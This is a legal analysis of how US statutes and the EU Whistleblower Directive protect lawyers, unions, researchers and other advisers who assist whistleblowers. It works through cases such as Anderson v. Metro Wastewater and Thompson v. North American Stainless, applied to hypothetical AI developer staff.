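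The Clean Water Act, the Solid Waste Disposal Act and the Superfund law (CERCLA, which governs the clean-up of contaminated sites) use "representative wording". They forbid retaliation against "any employee or any authorized representative of employees". Judge O'Brien, in *Anderson v. United States Department of Labor*, a federal appeals court decision of 2005, set the two texts next to each other:

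| | Request wording | Representative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who must not retaliate? | An employer | Any person |
| Against whom? | An employee | An employee or an authorized representative of employees |
| Over whose actions? | The employee's, or those of someone acting at the employee's request | The employee's or the representative's |
| What harm counts? | Dismissal, or discrimination in pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment | Firing, or discrimination "in any other way" |
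| Who may bring a claim? | The employee | The employee or a representative of employees |

Suppose a worker at a chemical plant asks a lawyer to report a leak to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The plant fires the worker and persuades the lawyer's biggest client to leave. The worker has a claim under either wording, but the lawyer has one only under the representative wording, and would still have to show that losing a client this way counts as discrimination. The lawyer's claim could therefore depend on whether the chemical leaked into a river, which the Clean Water Act covers, or into the air.

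Congress does not seem to have planned this difference. The Senate report on the nuclear law described its whistleblower section as "substantially identical" to those in the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, although those two differ on whether they protect a worker's representative.

The Superfund law protects a worker's representative for giving information to a state or the federal government, starting a proceeding or testifying in one. It does not list private advice to a worker, so a lawyer who only tells a worker how to report a leak may not be protected.

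The laws also differ on whom a victim can bring a claim against. Under the nuclear law, a Labor Department judge dismissed a claim against a power company's outside law firm because the firm was not an "employer", according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. The wording that protects representatives covers retaliation by any "person", which could include a law firm or an individual manager. In 2001, one member of the department's appeal board argued that individuals might be liable under the Superfund and solid waste laws, but the other two members declined to decide the point.

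### Adrienne Anderson and the Denver sewage board

The leading case on both wordings concerns Adrienne Anderson, an environmental activist who taught part-time at the University of Colorado. In 1994 she worked as a consultant for the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers, a union that represented laboratory staff at the Metro Wastewater Reclamation District. Metro treats sewage for about 1.3 million people around Denver. The mayors and other chief executives of its member cities appointed the 59 directors who ran it.

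The union's contract with Metro had expired in 1993, and the union wanted a sympathetic member on the board. The Denver mayor's labour liaison invited it to suggest someone. It suggested Anderson, whom the mayor appointed in February 1996.

Before Anderson took her seat that July, the board had settled a lawsuit over the Lowry landfill, a Superfund site. Metro agreed to pay $1.9 million, contribute $400,000 to a sewer line and treat contaminated water from the site. Anderson believed that the water contained plutonium, which Metro could not remove, and that the resulting sludge would end up as fertiliser on farmland. Metro denied any danger, and the courts never decided who was right.

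On 2 April 1997 Anderson spoke against the plan at an EPA hearing, introducing herself as a member of Metro's board. Two weeks later the chairman warned her by letter that the board might censure her if she gave her own opinions without making clear that she was not speaking for Metro. She complained to the Labor Department in May, without a lawyer. She later added allegations, including that Metro had ruled her out of order at meetings, altered minutes, defamed her and worked to stop her reappointment.

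The case then went back and forth for eight years.

1. *June 1997.* OSHA found for Anderson under the three laws with representative wording. It told Metro to withdraw its warning letters publicly.

2. *February 1998.* A Labor Department judge dismissed her case without a hearing because she had no document showing that Metro's workers had made her their representative.

3. *March 2000.* The department's appeal body revived it. The Administrative Review Board's *Anderson v. Metro Wastewater Reclamation District* (2000) defined an authorized representative as "any person requested by any employee or group of employees" to speak or act for them on matters the environmental laws cover. A union could make the request too. Union officers had sworn that they asked Anderson to serve as their representative and directed her on which issues to raise, so she was entitled to a hearing.

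4. *September 2001.* After seven days of evidence, a second judge ruled for her on all seven laws. Di Nardi (2001), in *Anderson v. Metro Wastewater Reclamation District*, listed ten acts of retaliation, including forcing her to use open-records requests to get information and then charging her for it. He awarded $150,000 in compensatory damages, $150,000 in punitive damages and $125,000 for emotional distress. He also ordered Metro to apologise in a full-page newspaper advertisement.

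5. *May 2003.* The Review Board, with different members, reversed the award and dismissed her case.

6. *September 2005.* The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five other states, upheld the dismissal.

The appeals court found the request wording the easier question. O'Brien held that it protects an employee whose representative speaks up, but that only the employee can sue, and only over retaliation against the employee. Anderson was not Metro's employee, so her claims under those four laws failed. Di Nardi had based the $150,000 in punitive damages on two of them, the drinking water and toxic substances laws, so Anderson would probably have lost that money even if she had won under the other three laws.

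### What makes someone an authorized representative

Under the remaining three laws, Anderson had to show that she was an authorized representative of Metro's employees. The Administrative Review Board gave two reasons why she was not in *Anderson v. Metro Wastewater Reclamation District* (2003).

The first was her seat as a Metro director. Colorado law required directors to represent the citizens of the city that appointed them, and Metro's bylaws made them fiduciaries of the district, who had to put its interests first. In the board's view, a director could not serve "two masters". The union could hope she would vote its way but had no power to tell her how to vote.

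The second was a lack of proof. The Review Board required "some tangible act" by which workers select or authorize their representative. Anderson's 1994 consulting contract with the union would have met that test, but it had ended in early 1995. Her evidence from her time as a director was testimony from union officers, an award from the union and a $5,000 cheque towards her legal costs. The Review Board decided that this showed sympathy and collaboration, but that she was "at best, self-authorized". Two workers whom Metro had fired had also gone to her for help, but that did not make her their representative either.

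That is a strict reading of the evidence. The union's president had sworn that Anderson was its authorized representative and took its direction, and the Review Board acknowledged that he had the power to choose a representative. The Board discounted his statement because he gave no details of what the union had authorized her to do or how it could make her follow its wishes.

The appeals court accepted both reasons. It also doubted that Anderson's treatment was "discrimination", calling it part of the "rough and tumble of politics". That reasoning might not help a company that blacklisted a worker's lawyer, since the lawyer would hold no political office. But the court did not say generally what would count as discrimination against a non-employee.

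O'Brien wrote that by "authorized representative" Congress could have meant to protect only people employed by a union or under contract to represent workers, "i.e. an attorney or union". He mentioned this reading to show that the term was ambiguous, and did not rule that lawyers are covered. But even this narrow reading would include a lawyer whom a worker has formally engaged.

The three readings would probably treat advisers like this, if the advisers had gone to an agency on the worker's behalf:

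| Adviser | Anyone a worker asks (2000 ruling) | Tangible act of selection (2003 and 2005 rulings) | Union staff and people under contract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer with a signed engagement letter | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Support group with the worker's written authority but no contract | Covered | Probably covered | Probably not |
| Researcher asked over the phone to explain test results to officials | Covered | Doubtful | Not covered |
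| Campaigner acting on their own initiative | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A lawyer is covered only while acting for a client. In *Slavin v. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory* (2003, summarised in the U.S. Department of Labor's digest), a lawyer who had represented whistleblowers said that the Energy Department and its contractors had encouraged online discussion groups to censor or ban him. The Review Board rejected his claim because he had not shown that he was posting on behalf of a particular client. A lawyer who publicly criticises an industry between cases would not be covered either.

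It is less clear whether the company has to know about the appointment. Metro argued before Di Nardi that it could not be liable for retaliating against a workers' representative if nobody had told it she was one. Neither the Review Board nor the appeals court made notice a separate requirement, though both counted the lack of it against her. A whistleblower who wants to stay anonymous would have trouble meeting a notice requirement, because a letter naming the adviser's client would identify the whistleblower.

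Workers may also disagree about who speaks for them. In April 2000, 21 of Metro's laboratory staff wrote to their union that they did not support its campaign over Lowry, which they associated with Anderson's "personal agenda". Under the 2000 ruling, their objection would not matter as long as one employee had asked Anderson to act.

Anderson may have had a better claim that the courts never considered. After she left the board in 1998, the union hired her as a part-time consultant to keep fighting the Lowry plan. By then she had no duty to Denver's citizens and was again paid by the union. Some of the alleged reprisals came later, such as an order to leave Metro's property when she arrived for a press conference in 2000. But her lawyers didn't argue that she was a representative during this period until their reply brief to the appeals court, which was too late.

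### What the end of Chevron leaves open

The appeals court deferred to the Review Board's "tangible act" test rather than choosing a test itself. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, even if they would have preferred another. The Labor Department's lawyers, Radzely, Mandel and colleagues, relied on this rule in *Brief for the Secretary of Labor*. They pointed out that no statute or regulation defined "authorized representative" and argued that the Review Board's reading therefore deserved "controlling deference". O'Brien agreed that Congress's intent was "far from clear" and held only that the test was permissible.

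In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. It added that overruling *Chevron* did not in itself undo earlier decisions that relied on it. *Anderson* therefore remains binding in the Tenth Circuit unless a court finds a further reason to abandon it. Courts elsewhere, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, can now choose among the three readings without deferring to the department.

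They might still end up with the same test. O'Brien looked up "authorized" and "representative" in dictionaries and thought that together they appeared to require "some sort of tangible delegation". A lawyer arguing for the broader reading could point to the legislative history that persuaded the Review Board in 2000. Congress modelled the Clean Water Act's section partly on a 1969 coal mine safety law, and the conference report on that law described a miners' representative as "any individual or organization that represents any group of miners". O'Brien found this unhelpful because the report explained "representative" but not "authorized".

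The ruling on request wording is more secure because the court considered that text plain and did not need to defer to anyone. An adviser who wanted to bring a personal claim under the nuclear or clean air law would have to persuade a court that the *Anderson* court misread that text.

### Outsiders who count as employees

Some outsiders can use the request-wording laws because they are employees of another company. In *Hill v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1989), staff of a nuclear safety consultancy had investigated and disclosed problems at the authority's plants. They claimed that the authority retaliated by cutting back the consultancy's contract and refusing to renegotiate it, and that they lost their jobs as a result. The Secretary of Labor allowed their claim under the nuclear law to go ahead. She noted that the law forbids an employer to discriminate against "any employee", not "its"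 employees, but she limited the ruling to the facts of that case.

The owner of such a firm has less protection. In *Demski v. Indiana Michigan Power* (2004), the president and sole shareholder of a company that supplied workers to a nuclear plant said she lost her contracts for raising safety concerns. The Review Board held that she was a contractor and an employer, not an employee, and so had no claim.

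If an AI law copied the nuclear law's wording, staff at an outside evaluator such as METR might be able to rely on *Hill* when they lose their jobs because a developer cancelled the evaluator's contract over their findings. The evaluator itself could not rely on it, and a self-employed expert probably couldn't either. *Hill* also wouldn't give much help to a charity's lawyer who is sued or smeared by the developer, because these laws deal with harm to someone's employment.

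### The Mine Act's representative of miners

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 goes further than the environmental laws because it lets miners' representatives accompany government inspectors around a mine and examine the company's safety records. Section 105(c) protects them while they do this. The appeals court in *Vulcan Construction Materials, L.P. v. Federal Mine Safety & Health Review Commission* quoted the key words, which forbid anyone to discriminate against miners, their representatives or job applicants, or to "interfere with the exercise of the statutory rights" of any of them. The interference clause matters to representatives from outside the mine because the company can't fire them.

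A representative need not be a miner or belong to a recognised union. In *SOL (MSHA) v. Benjamin Coal* (Koutras, 1987), a judge upheld a complaint against a company that had kept miners' chosen representatives from joining an inspection. The judge found that the miners could choose a union for this purpose even though it was not the mine's bargaining agent. The company had to stop blocking the representatives and pay $100. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Kerr-McGee Coal Corporation v. Secretary of Labor* (1993) confirmed that union agents who do not work at the mine can serve as representatives.

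Under the regulations, two or more miners formally appoint a representative, and the company must post the appointment at the mine once it has been notified. This removes the doubts about selection and notice that hurt Anderson. The process works well for a union that wants the company to know it is there, but much less well for an engineer who is quietly consulting a lawyer.

Michael Wilson's case shows how an outsider's claim works. *Wilson v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (Rogers and Millett, 2017) recounts that Wilson worked at the Parkway coal mine in Kentucky, became a miners' representative in 2014 and kept that role after he retired in May 2015. A few weeks later, he was reading the mine's safety inspection reports in a bath house when a miner, Jim Browning, leaned over him. Browning accused him of looking for violations, complained that Wilson was taking money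 out of his pocket and repeatedly told him to go home. The mine superintendent led Browning away after a few minutes, and the company suspended Browning without pay for the rest of the day.

The Labor Department declined to bring a case, so Wilson brought his own against Browning. The judges applied a two-part test proposed by the department: whether a reasonable miners' representative would see the conduct as tending to interfere with their rights and, if so, whether the person who engaged in it had a legitimate reason important enough to outweigh the harm. Wilson lost on the first part because the incident was short, happened once and took place in front of witnesses, and because Browning was an hourly worker with no authority over the mine or its records.

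Wilson's case still helps other representatives. The judge who first heard it had held against him that he kept reading the reports. The appeals court called this a legal error, because the test is how a reasonable representative would see the conduct, not whether Wilson himself gave in. A representative who stands up to a threat can therefore still complain about it. The court did not decide whether a representative can sue a miner who is not a manager, or whether the First Amendment protected what Browning said.

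Wilson did better against Armstrong Coal, the company that ran the mine. In January 2018 a judge ruled it liable for interference over the removal of miners' representatives' phone numbers and addresses. The judge reasoned that the removal made it harder for miners to report safety concerns in private, and treated the ability to reach an outside representative confidentially as part of the miners' own rights (Andrews, 2018, *Wilson v. Armstrong Coal Company, Inc*). Later that year another outside representative, Marshall Justice, complained that a different company had interfered with his right to join inspections and see the mine map. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission let his claim proceed in its *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss*.

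The legal basis for outside representatives in mines also depends partly on judicial deference. In a 1995 case against Thunder Basin Coal, Judge Kane upheld an order against the company because it rested on a "permissible construction of the statute", the same standard that the court later used in *Anderson*. After *Loper Bright*, a mine company could ask a court in another part of the country to reconsider the question. The company would find it hard to win, because the 1969 conference report described representatives so broadly.

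The Mine Act's protection of a miners' representative depends on the rights that come with the role. AI company staff cannot appoint someone to accompany a government inspector or read a developer's test records, because no federal law gives a representative those rights. An AI law that copied the Mine Act's interference clause would also need a right for the clause to protect, such as a right to consult an adviser in confidence.

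### Filing a complaint for someone else

Many whistleblower laws let another person file a retaliation complaint for the worker, which can help the worker meet a filing deadline. In a recent tax case, a woman named Barhaghi said her employer had fired her for complaining about tax violations. She had 180 days to file with OSHA, and her online complaint of 2 March 2023 was too late. But her father swore that he had phoned OSHA for her on 4 January, which would have been just in time.

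A Labor Department judge refused to accept the father's call as a complaint, reasoning that people generally cannot assert someone else's rights in court. In February 2026 the Administrative Review Board overturned that decision. Under the law and its regulations, a worker may "have any person file" a complaint on their behalf, a phone call is enough, and the date of the call counts as the date of filing. The father was not trying to take his daughter's place in the case. The board sent the case back for a judge to decide whether he had called in time.

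The four environmental and nuclear laws with request wording contain nearly the same phrase. It could matter even more under the clean air, drinking water and toxic substances laws, which allow only 30 days to file a complaint. A support group that hears from a worker on the 29th day can still meet the deadline by phoning OSHA on the worker's behalf.

But the right to file does not protect the person who files. The tax law forbids retaliation only against employees, so if Barhaghi's employer had sued her father over the call or tried to ruin his business, he would have had no claim under that law.

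## Do US fraud, securities and civil rights laws protect people who assist a whistleblower?

The Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbid threatening someone for helping another person use their rights under those laws, and the helper can sue. Barhaghi's father would probably have had his own claim if his daughter had complained about housing discrimination instead of tax. An AI developer is more likely to face the fraud and securities laws, which mostly protect people who work for a company or have a contract with it.

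### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act penalises fraud on the federal government. It could apply to a developer that sold a model to a federal agency and knowingly lied about safety tests that the contract required. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department takes over, or 25 to 30% if it doesn't. That person doesn't have to work for the company, so an outside adviser could in principle bring a case and collect a share.

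Protection from retaliation is narrower. Title 31 of the U.S. Code gives relief to "any employee, contractor, or agent" who suffers discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment" because of "lawful acts done by the employee, contractor, agent or associated others" to stop the fraud. Claimants have three years to sue and, if they win, can get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

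The acts of "associated others", which may include a whistleblower's lawyer or a friendly researcher, count under the law, but relief goes only to "that employee, contractor, or agent". If a researcher reports the fraud with the engineer's help, the developer may not fire the engineer over it. If the developer persuades a university to drop the researcher's project, the researcher has no claim against the developer. The request wording in the nuclear and clean air laws has a similar effect, except that here the associate need not have acted at the employee's request.

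Congress added the phrase in 2009 with relatives and colleagues in mind. In the Congressional Record (2009), Representative Howard Berman, who had sponsored an earlier bill on the same problems, said it was meant to deter indirect retaliation such as "firing a spouse or child of the person who blew the whistle". He was speaking two weeks after the law took effect, so a court might give his explanation little weight. The 2009 text also fitted his example badly because it referred to acts done "on behalf of" associated others. According to amendment notes published by Justia, Congress reworded it in 2010 so that acts by the associates themselves would count. The Eleventh Circuit's *Annotations and Comments*, which accompany its model jury instructions, repeat Berman's explanation. On this reading, a fired spouse can sue only if they worked for the same employer as the whistleblower.

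Berman also quoted a lawyer's testimony that the "relentless, zealous pursuit" of cases by whistleblowers and their counsel had produced many of the largest recoveries. Congress had heard that the lawyers were important, but it gave them no protection of their own.

No whistleblower's lawyer seems to have tried to bring a claim as an "agent" in any reported case. The main obstacle is that the lawyer is the whistleblower's agent, not the company's. Judge Southwick (2016) explained why that matters in *United States ex rel. Bias v. Tangipahoa Parish School Board*. Ronald Bias, a Marine who taught military training at a Louisiana high school, reported that school staff were misusing the programme's money. He said that the principal then berated him and spread rumours about him. The school board argued that it was not his employer because the Marine Corps paid him.

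Southwick noted that in 2009 Congress removed the word "employer" from the section and added contractors and agents to the people it protects. He held that this widened the range of possible defendants but was not "a license to sue anyone". A claimant can sue only those who employ them, have a contract with them or use them as an agent, and the retaliation must affect that relationship. Ropes & Gray's *Fifth Circuit Holds Non-Employee Agent Is Protected by False Claims Act* (2016) reports that Bias could go ahead with his claim because he had plausibly described himself as the board's agent. The principal supervised him and assessed his work, but a developer has no such control over the engineer's lawyer.

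An outside evaluator with a contract is better protected. If a developer cancelled the contract because the evaluator had tried to stop a fraud on the government, the evaluator could sue as a "contractor". It might be able to sue even if it is an organisation. Zuckerman Law's *Can a Government Contractor Bring a False Claims Act Whistleblower Retaliation Claim?* describes a case, *Munson Hardisty*, in which the whistleblower was a company, though the firm calls this fairly unusual. The contractor in *Demski*, by contrast, had no claim under the nuclear law.

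Some advisers could also use the Act against their own employer. In *O'Hara v. NIKA Technologies* (2017), a federal appeals court held that a whistleblower can sue an employer for retaliation even if the disclosure was about someone else. O'Hara lost on other grounds, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. Suppose a junior lawyer helps the engineer expose fraud, and the law firm dismisses the lawyer to please the developer, which is also a client. The lawyer could sue the firm, which was their employer, but not the developer.

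It is unclear whether the False Claims Act protects advisers who used to work for the developer, a group that may include many members of staff coalitions. In *Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021), the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that "employee" includes a former employee, so a man could sue a hospital that he said had blacklisted him after dismissing him. The Tenth Circuit had decided the opposite in *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018). Debbi Potts had left a college and then complained about it to its accreditor. The college sued her for allegedly breaking a promise not to disparage it, and the court held that the Act did not protect her because she had already left. A former OpenAI researcher who helps current staff could face the same kind of suit.

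A claimant may not be able to sue the individual managers responsible. In *Howell v. Town of Ball*, the Fifth Circuit allowed a claim against the town that had employed Howell but not against individual officials, according to Ropes & Gray's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FCA's Anti-Retaliation Provision Cannot Be Used Against Individuals* (2016).

### Securities law

Two securities laws protect people who report that a company has misled investors. The older one, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, applies to companies that register securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or must file reports with it. It may not cover a privately held AI developer.

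The Act, as published by GovInfo, protects "an employee" for acts done to "provide information, cause information to be provided, or otherwise assist in an investigation". An engineer who asks her lawyer to send test results to the SEC has caused information to be provided, so the company may not fire her for the lawyer's letter, but the Act does not protect the lawyer. An employee who helps with a colleague's report also has some protection if the help amounts to assisting an investigation.

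The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a longer list of people who must not retaliate than the False Claims Act, including a public company's officers, contractors, subcontractors and agents. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a public company's private contractor may not retaliate against the contractor's own staff. Justice Ginsburg reasoned that Congress was responding to Enron's collapse, where outside accountants and lawyers had seen the fraud but feared to report it. If an outside evaluator punished an employee for reporting a public company's fraud, the ruling would help that employee. It would not help the engineer's lawyer, because the lawyer's firm works for the engineer and is not the company's contractor.

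The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 defines a whistleblower as "any individual" who gives the SEC information about a securities violation, or two or more individuals acting jointly. Whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30% of the penalties in a case that brings in more than $1 million. Outsiders can qualify, and their information can come from their own analysis. A researcher who used published material to show that a developer had misdescribed its tests might therefore earn an award, alone or with the engineer. Lawyers generally can't claim an award for what a client told them in confidence.

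Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation, however, applies only to an "employer" that discriminates against a whistleblower in the terms and conditions of employment. The researcher could receive millions of dollars from the SEC and still have no claim if the developer sued or blacklisted them. The ban also doesn't cover employees who have not reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect a vice-president who had complained to senior managers but had not gone to the SEC before his dismissal. Nor would it protect an engineer who has spoken only to her lawyer. Sarbanes-Oxley, a separate law, may protect an internal complaint.

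Under Dodd-Frank, anyone who wants to report anonymously and later claim an award must have a lawyer. The whistleblower signs the form under penalty of perjury and leaves it with the lawyer, who checks the client's identity, certifies that the form is complete and gives the SEC the lawyer's own name and contact details. The whistleblower can stay anonymous until the SEC is ready to pay. Until then, the lawyer is the only person who can be identified from the file. Although Congress required the lawyer to take this role, it gave the lawyer no claim against a company that retaliates for it.

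The SEC's Rule 21F-17 bars anyone from taking "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with the commission's staff about a possible violation. It applies outside employment and covers more than confidentiality agreements. The SEC first used it in 2015 against the engineering company KBR, which paid $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal inquiries that it might discipline them for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. In January 2024 a J.P. Morgan business paid $18 million for asking retail clients to sign agreements that kept them from contacting the SEC on their own initiative. Those clients were not employees, so the rule can also protect a whistleblower's adviser who wants to speak to the SEC.

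The rule gives an adviser less help in the earlier stages. It protects communication with the SEC, so a developer that warns staff not to consult an outside researcher could argue that it has not impeded any. The SEC might answer that an engineer who can't get advice is unlikely to report. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so an adviser who is threatened can complain but cannot claim damages under it.

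### Federal employees who help each other

Section 2302(b)(9)(B) of title 5 explicitly forbids a federal agency to punish an employee or job applicant for "testifying for or otherwise lawfully assisting any individual" in using a legal right to appeal, complain or bring a grievance. A scientist at a federal agency who helped a colleague file a complaint about a suppressed AI test could rely on it. So can union representatives who work for the government. In a decision published by Cetient, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, gave representing colleagues in grievances as an example of protected activity. A private lawyer who helped with the same grievance would have no claim under this section, because it covers only decisions about federal jobs.

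The word "lawfully" limits how a helper may assist. In the Tenth Circuit case *Baca v. Department of the Army* (2020), Larry Baca, a supervising engineer at the White Sands missile range, reported that a colleague had slammed a door into another man. The next day he asked a witness for a written statement. An employee who overheard them testified that Baca pressed the witness for almost three hours and told him to "paint the picture". The witness refused to write the statement. When he later wrote one for his own supervisor, he could not even confirm that the colleague had slammed the door.

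The Army dismissed Baca on charges that also included showing colleagues pornography and insulting them. He argued that he had been helping Alvidrez exercise his right to report an assault, and that Army policy required him, as a supervisor, to look into it. The court accepted that he might have had such a duty, but held that trying to intimidate a witness is not lawful assistance. It compared him to a railway union president whose harassment of witnesses in an investigation went beyond protected union activity.

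Baca lost this protection even though the judge who first heard the case had found too little evidence that he had interfered with an investigation. A helper can therefore lose protection without proof that they caused harm. But the facts were extreme, and the court did not need to decide where persuasion becomes intimidation. Baca's conduct was very different from that of a lawyer or organiser who asks a reluctant engineer once or twice to confirm a colleague's account.

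### Interference clauses in civil rights law

The interference clauses in the ADA and the Fair Housing Act expressly protect helpers. The ADA clause, section 12203(b) of title 42, makes it unlawful to coerce, intimidate, threaten or interfere with any individual for "having aided or encouraged any other individual" to use a right under the Act. The Fair Housing Act clause, section 3617 of the same title, is almost identical. Neither requires the helper to be an employee or to have a formal appointment. Adrienne Anderson lost under the representative wording because she had no such appointment.

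The leading case on advocates for disabled people is that of Susan Barker, who taught children with disabilities for the education office of Riverside County, California. She and a colleague complained to the US Department of Education that the office was denying those children the education the law required. She said her supervisors then intimidated her, left her out of meetings, moved her to sites further from home and cut her caseload until she felt forced to resign. A trial judge dismissed her case because she was not disabled herself.

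Judge Pregerson (2009), in *Barker v. Riverside County Office of Education*, reversed that decision. He relied on the phrases "any individual" and "any person aggrieved", which Congress had not limited to people with disabilities. He also reasoned that those who teach people with disabilities are among the most likely to notice mistreatment and speak up about it. The ruling allowed Barker to sue but did not find that she had proved her case. Because she worked for the office she was suing, her case did not test what happens to an outsider.

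Pregerson cited other cases that did. In *Weber v. Cranston School Committee* (2000), another appeals court held that a mother had standing to sue a school system for retaliating against her for trying to enforce her child's rights. He also cited a 1997 ruling that a drug and alcohol treatment centre could sue a city that had denied it a building permit, so organisations as well as individuals can have a claim.

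Housing law provides the nearest parallel to a group that supports AI whistleblowers. In *Walker v. City of Lakewood* (2001), a non-profit provided fair housing services under a contract with a California city. It helped tenants with a discrimination suit and said the city retaliated by delaying payments and not renewing the contract. The Ninth Circuit held that the group could sue. The word "encouraged" in the Fair Housing Act can cover much less help than that. In *Linkletter v. Western & Southern Financial Group* (2017), an insurance company withdrew a job offer to a woman who had signed a petition supporting a women's residence in its dispute with the company. The Sixth Circuit allowed her claim under the Act to proceed.

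A helper still has to show real interference. In *Camfield*, an unpublished decision, the Ninth Circuit (2020) ruled against a mother whose child's school required her to give 24 hours' notice before visiting. She had no evidence that the rule hindered her work on her child's behalf, and the school had not refused her any meeting or event. Under the same approach, a developer that only required advisers to give notice before visiting its offices would probably not be liable. The remedy can also be weak. When an ADA claim concerns a private business's services to the public, the person suing can usually get legal fees and a court order to stop the interference, but no damages.

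### Harming one person to punish another

A company may try to hurt a person who complained by punishing someone else who gave no help. The Supreme Court considered this kind of retaliation in *Thompson v. North American Stainless* (2011). Miriam Regalado had filed a sex discrimination charge against the steel company where she and her fiancé, Eric Thompson, both worked. The company fired Thompson three weeks after it learned of the charge. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers discrimination at work.

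Justice Scalia treated the case as two questions. The first was whether the company had retaliated unlawfully against Regalado. He thought it clearly had, because a reasonable worker might well keep quiet if she knew that her fiancé would lose his job. The court declined to list which relationships count, but Scalia wrote that firing a close relative would almost always qualify, while a milder reprisal against a mere acquaintance almost never would.

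The harder question was whether Thompson could sue over it. Title VII gives a claim to any "person claiming to be aggrieved", and the company argued that this meant only the person who had complained. The court chose a middle reading, under which the claimant must fall within the "zone of interests" that the law protects. That would exclude, for example, a shareholder who lost money because the company fired a valuable employee out of racism. Thompson qualified because he was an employee and because the company hurt him in order to hurt Regalado.

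An outside adviser meets only the second of those conditions, and one appeals court has required the first. In *Simmons v. UBS Financial Services* (2020), a man who sold life insurance to the bank's clients lost access to its offices after his daughter, a UBS employee, complained of pregnancy discrimination. The Fifth Circuit held that he could not sue under Title VII because he had never worked for UBS. Most lawyers or researchers would have no stronger a case than his, since he lost business because of a close relative's complaint.

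The engineer herself might have a stronger claim under *Thompson*. If a developer ruined her lawyer's practice to make an example of her, she could argue that this was retaliation against her. That argument works under Title VII because the Supreme Court has held that the statute's retaliation clause is not limited to harm at work. It would be harder to make under the False Claims Act, Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank, because all three refer to the terms and conditions of employment, and an attack on her lawyer does not change her job or salary.

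### The criminal law on informants

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also made it a crime, under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), to retaliate against people who inform law enforcement. The ban covers "any action harmful to any person", including interference with their livelihood, and applies even if they reported only a possible federal offence (OpenJurist). The maximum sentence is ten years. The ban does not require an employment relationship, so it protects a lawyer or researcher as much as an engineer.

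A lawsuit can count as the harmful action. In *United States v. Camick* (2015), the Tenth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had sued a woman after she reported him to the authorities for using a false identity. A developer with a genuine trade secret claim would be much harder to prosecute, because prosecutors have to prove that the developer meant to retaliate.

Section 1513(e) does not cover most of what advisers do. A lawyer who sends the FBI evidence of fraud is protected, but a researcher who only explains the scores to the engineer is not, because the researcher has given law enforcement no information. Reports to state regulators are not protected either, nor are warnings about dangers that involve no federal crime. Protection against threats is also weak. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scope Of 18 U.S.C. 1513*, an archived manual, describes the section as covering threats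 and attempts, but those words appear in the subsections on violence and not in subsection (e).

Victims of a 1513(e) violation may be able to sue under the federal racketeering law, which allows triple damages for harm caused by a pattern of certain crimes, including this one. A single act of retaliation would not normally be enough. In *DeGuelle v. Camilli* (2011), an appeals court let such a claim proceed. It was brought by a former employee in a company's tax department who had reported suspected tax fraud and lost his job. He later lost the case on other grounds.

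### How the laws compare

For an adviser who has no job or contract with the developer, the position under each law is roughly this:

| Law | Does a helper's act protect the employee? | May the outside adviser sue? | Who can be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Yes, acts by "associated others" count | No | The claimant's employer, contract partner or principal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, if the employee caused the information to be provided | No | A public company and its officers, contractors, subcontractors and agents |
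| Dodd-Frank Act | Probably, if a lawyer reports to the SEC for the employee | No | The whistleblower's employer |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | It protects contact with the SEC, not the job | No, only the SEC can act | Any person |
| 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(9)(B) | Not addressed | No, only federal employees and applicants have a claim | A federal agency |
| ADA, 42 U.S.C. 12203(b) | Probably, if the helper was assisting with an ADA right | Yes | Anyone who interferes, though remedies vary |
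| Fair Housing Act, 42 U.S.C. 3617 | Probably, if the helper was assisting with a housing right | Yes | Anyone who interferes |
| Title VII, after *Thompson* | Yes, if the two people are close | Not in the Fifth Circuit; uncertain elsewhere | The employer |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Not addressed | No, only prosecutors can act | Anyone who retaliates |

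## How do other countries protect people who help whistleblowers?

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires all 27 member states to protect people who help a whistleblower, whatever industry the whistleblower works in. Each state writes the directive's minimum protections into its own law, so an outside adviser's rights depend on the country.

The Directive mainly protects "reporting persons", who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. They can report to their employer or directly to an authority, and in some circumstances they can go public, for instance if the authority takes no appropriate action or the danger is imminent. The Directive covers areas such as product safety, data protection and network security. It also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach.

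### Who counts as a facilitator

The Directive calls a protected helper a "facilitator" and defines the term in four parts. A facilitator is a natural person (a human being, not an organisation) who assists in the reporting process, in a work-related context, and whose assistance should be confidential. Suppose the engineer with the worrying cyberattack results now works at a developer's European office. Four people who might help her report would fare roughly like this:

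| Helper | Natural person? | Work-related context? | Confidential help? | Facilitator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague who helps her write the report | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they keep it private | Yes |
| A union official who advises her | Yes | Probably | Yes | Very probably |
| An outside lawyer who drafts the report | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Arguably |
| A campaign group that supports her | No | Unclear | Depends on the group | No, though individual staff might be |

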